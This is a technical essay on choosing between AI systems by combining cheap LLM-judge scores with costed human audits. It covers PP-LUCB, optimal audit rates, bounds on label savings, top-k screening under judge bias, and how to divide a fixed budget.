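The November revision of *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* proves that no procedure can reliably select the better candidate without human audits if the judge's bias may differ between candidates. The proof uses two candidates, A and B, and the judge gives each a score of 0 or 1 with equal probability. When the judge gives A a 0, people give it 0.2, and when the judge gives it a 1, people give it 1.0, so A's true average is 0.6. For B the human scores are 0 and 0.8, so its true average is 0.4. If the two candidates' human scores are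 swapped, B is better, but the judge's scores have the same distribution. A rule based on the judge's scores alone therefore picks A equally often in both situations, so it must be wrong at least half the time in one of them, even with unlimited queries.

The procedure, PP-LUCB, applies LUCB to the corrected averages. Each time it runs the leading system or its closest rival on a new case, the judge scores the result. The procedure then decides at random whether to send it to a person as well. The probability of sending it is higher where the judge has usually been less accurate, and never below a fixed minimum.

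For a given number of audits, the best probability of auditing an item is proportional to the square root of the average squared difference between human and judge for that type of item. If that average is five times as large for complaints as for routine requests, complaints should be audited at 2.24 times the rate. In one set of simulations, this rule roughly halved the total cost compared with a uniform audit rate. In another, which had the same fivefold difference, it saved only 7.8% because it first had to estimate where the judge was unreliable, whereas it would have saved 21.2% if that had been known in advance.

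In the best-known result, three combinations of model and prompt sorted customer support tickets into five priority levels. The procedure found the best combination in all 40 trials while "achieving 90% audit cost reduction". The baseline is apparently auditing every case, and the trials fixed the audit rate at 10%, so the 90% follows from that setting and does not measure how few audits the task needed. Ao and colleagues report no run that audited every case, and such a run might have found the best combination with fewer cases.

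The test was also easy. The judge's prompt included the correct priority, which left little room for bias. All three combinations were about equally accurate, and the winner led by 0.17 on a 0-to-1 scale because the score penalized long responses. A program could have measured response length without any audits.

The 40 correct choices also don't show that the guarantee works at this scale. Ao and colleagues write that the gaps were large enough for the intervals to separate within 200 evaluations. But by their published formula, with a minimum audit rate of 10%, an interval after 200 evaluations extends more than 3 points either side of the estimate, on a scale 1 point long. Under that formula, separating the top two would take more than 300,000 evaluations of each. The trials must have used narrower intervals or returned the leader when time ran out. In a four-candidate experiment reported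 in the November revision, none of 1,000 PP-LUCB runs had stopped after 2,000 rounds.

The procedure did worse on harder tests. On MT-Bench, with six models to choose from and a judge that did not see the answer, it found the best model in 32% of trials, compared with 17% for guessing. In a test of six designs for a support queue, where the best designs led the next group by about 0.015, raising the audit rate from 6% to 50% increased the chance of picking one of the best from 75% to 85%. The correction is sound, but telling close candidates apart takes many audits.

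### The most that a judge can save

How many labels the judge saves depends on how well its scores track the human ones. The plain correction can even do worse than ignoring the judge, if the judge's errors vary more than the human scores do. A weighted version avoids this by relying less on a poor judge:

corrected average = human average on labelled answers + w × (judge's average on unlabelled answers − judge's average on labelled answers)

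With the best weight w, the variance formula from Chen and colleagues gives

share of labels saved = correlation² × share of answers left unlabelled

If nearly all of one candidate's answers are unlabelled, a correlation of 0.5 between the human and judge scores for its answers reduces the number of human labels needed by 25%, a correlation of 0.7 by 49% and a correlation of 0.9 by 81%. Repeat queries to the judge raise the correlation only by removing sampling noise.

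Dorner and colleagues proved in 2025 that a judge no better than the model it evaluates can save at most half of the reference labels. The formula above leads to the same limit for right-or-wrong labels. Suppose a model answers a share a of questions correctly, and the judge is equally often right about whether an answer is correct. A judge that accepts everything has exactly this accuracy and saves nothing. The most useful judge with this accuracy never accepts a wrong answer but rejects some right ones, and its squared correlation with the truth is

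1 − 1 ÷ (2a)

That saves 17% of the labels for a model with 60% accuracy and 44% for one with 90%, but the saving never reaches 50%. This limit matters most for the strongest models, because no better judge exists for them.

Savings in practice can be much smaller. Chen and colleagues used human votes from Chatbot Arena to compare Claude Opus 4 with three other models, with GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2 as judges and 10% of the votes as labels. The judges' estimated error rates imply savings of about 2% to 20%. With the best corrections, the 90% intervals for the win rate averaged 0.27 to 0.30 wide. A plain average of the same 41 to 49 votes would have given intervals about 0.24 to 0.26 wide, so the judges brought no measurable gain in precision.

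The limit applies to estimating an average. For selection, comparing two systems on the same questions depends on how well the judge predicts the difference between their answers. In Landesberg's main test, the overall correlation was 0.47, which would save 22% of the labels, but the within-prompt correlation was 0.27, which would save only 7%.

Selection can also save far more than half of the human labels, because it doesn't require estimating every candidate's average score. In a test added in the November revision, four combinations of model and prompt had to identify what bank customers wanted from 385 questions. One human label per question was enough to score all four. They gave the same answer on 338 questions, so labels for those questions could not affect the comparison. Finding a combination within one percentage point of the best took an average of 222 labels when questions were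 drawn from the whole set, 28 when they were drawn only from the 47 disputed questions, and 24 with adaptive sampling. Most of the 89% reduction from 222 to 24 came from agreement between the candidates, which would have helped just as much with a useless judge. Dorner and colleagues' limit therefore applies to the number of labels needed to measure a candidate, but not to the savings from leaving out labels that can't affect the choice.

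### Letting people settle the near-ties

When selecting single items such as research ideas, people save the most work by not reading the clear losers. *Top-k on a Budget* (Oettershagen, 2026) studies this for a cheap, noisy scorer and an expensive, exact one. To choose ten ideas, the group gets several cheap scores for each idea, puts an interval around each average, and finds the tenth-highest lower limit and the tenth-highest upper limit. The group accepts an idea if its lower limit is above the tenth-highest upper limit, and rejects it if its upper limit is below the tenth-highest lower limit. People read the other ideas and choose from them to fill the remaining places.

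How many ideas people must read depends on the number of near-ties. If every interval extends at most ε either side of its average, people read only ideas whose true quality is within 4ε of the tenth-best. Oettershagen proves that in some cases any method requires people to read a number of ideas proportional to the number within ε of the tenth-best.

People can often stop before reading every near-tie. An adaptive version picks one idea on each side of the cut, as LUCB does, but has a person read the less certain of the two. In a test that picked the ten most valuable of 100 training documents, plain screening needed 83.5 exact evaluations on average and the adaptive version needed 33.3. Also focusing the less precise scorer on uncertain documents reduced the average to 29.4. Both scorers in this test were calculations, so it did not involve an LLM judge or people.

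The guarantee assumes that the cheap scorer is unbiased. With a biased judge, the method may confidently throw out a good idea. The group can protect itself by widening every interval by the largest bias it thinks plausible, ignoring any bias that all the ideas share. If the judge's mean scores for the 200 ideas have a standard deviation of 1 point, unlimited queries would then leave about this many ideas for people to read:

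| Largest plausible bias | Ideas to read | Cost at $5 each |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 8 | $40 |
| 0.25 points | 22 | $110 |
| 0.5 points | 51 | $255 |
| 1 point | 128 | $640 |

The list is longer with a finite number of queries. Even an unbiased judge whose single scores have a standard deviation of 0.8 points would leave about 63 ideas undecided after 25 queries each, and 26 after 100 queries each. The largest bias is also hard to establish. If people read 59 random ideas and found none with a bias above 0.5 points, they could be 95% confident only that fewer than 5% of all such ideas have a larger bias than that.

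### Dividing one budget

Suppose a human label costs $5 and a judge query 5 cents, roughly the price of a Claude Fable 5.2 query with the marking instructions cached. To estimate one system's average with the weighted correction, the best share of answers to label is

√((1 − r²) ÷ r² × price of a query ÷ price of a label)

where r is the correlation between human and judge scores. Without a judge, $1,000 buys 200 labels. With one, the best plans are:

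| Correlation | Answers judged | Answers labelled | As precise as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 610 | 194 | 207 labels |
| 0.5 | 1,092 | 189 | 238 labels |
| 0.7 | 1,785 | 182 | 325 labels |
| 0.9 | 3,423 | 166 | 723 labels |

Even with an excellent judge, 83% of the budget is spent on human labels. With a poor one the share is 97%, and the judge is hardly worth setting up. The group can estimate the correlation between human and judge scores from its first few dozen labels. If it is comparing two systems on the same questions, it should instead use the correlation between the human and judge score differences for the two systems.

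For the 200 ideas, suppose the group has $250, a quarter of the cost of reading everything. The judge scores every idea, a person reads the highest scorers, and the person's ten favourites win. True quality has a standard deviation of 1 point and the sampling noise 0.8. The last two columns show recovery when the judge's bias varies between ideas with a standard deviation of 0.5 points or 1 point:

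| Queries per idea | Spent on the judge | Ideas read | Recovery, bias 0.5 | Recovery, bias 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 50, at random | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | $10 | 48 | 98% | 95% |
| 5 | $50 | 40 | 99% | 96% |
| 10 | $100 | 30 | 99% | 94% |
| 20 | $200 | 10 | 88% | 70% |

The group should spend most of the budget on human reading, but the exact split makes little difference as long as the judge is queried one to ten times per idea. The last plan does badly because a person who reads only ten ideas has none to reject. A single pass by the judge adds about 30 percentage points over reading ideas at random, and having a person choose among the top 40 removes most of the harm from the judge's bias.

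These figures treat the reader's opinion as the true quality. The experts who scored ideas for *InsightPro* often disagreed, so part of the 99% would be agreement with one person's taste. Having a second person read the ten ideas ranked around tenth place would cost $50, as much as five more judge queries for every idea in the pool.
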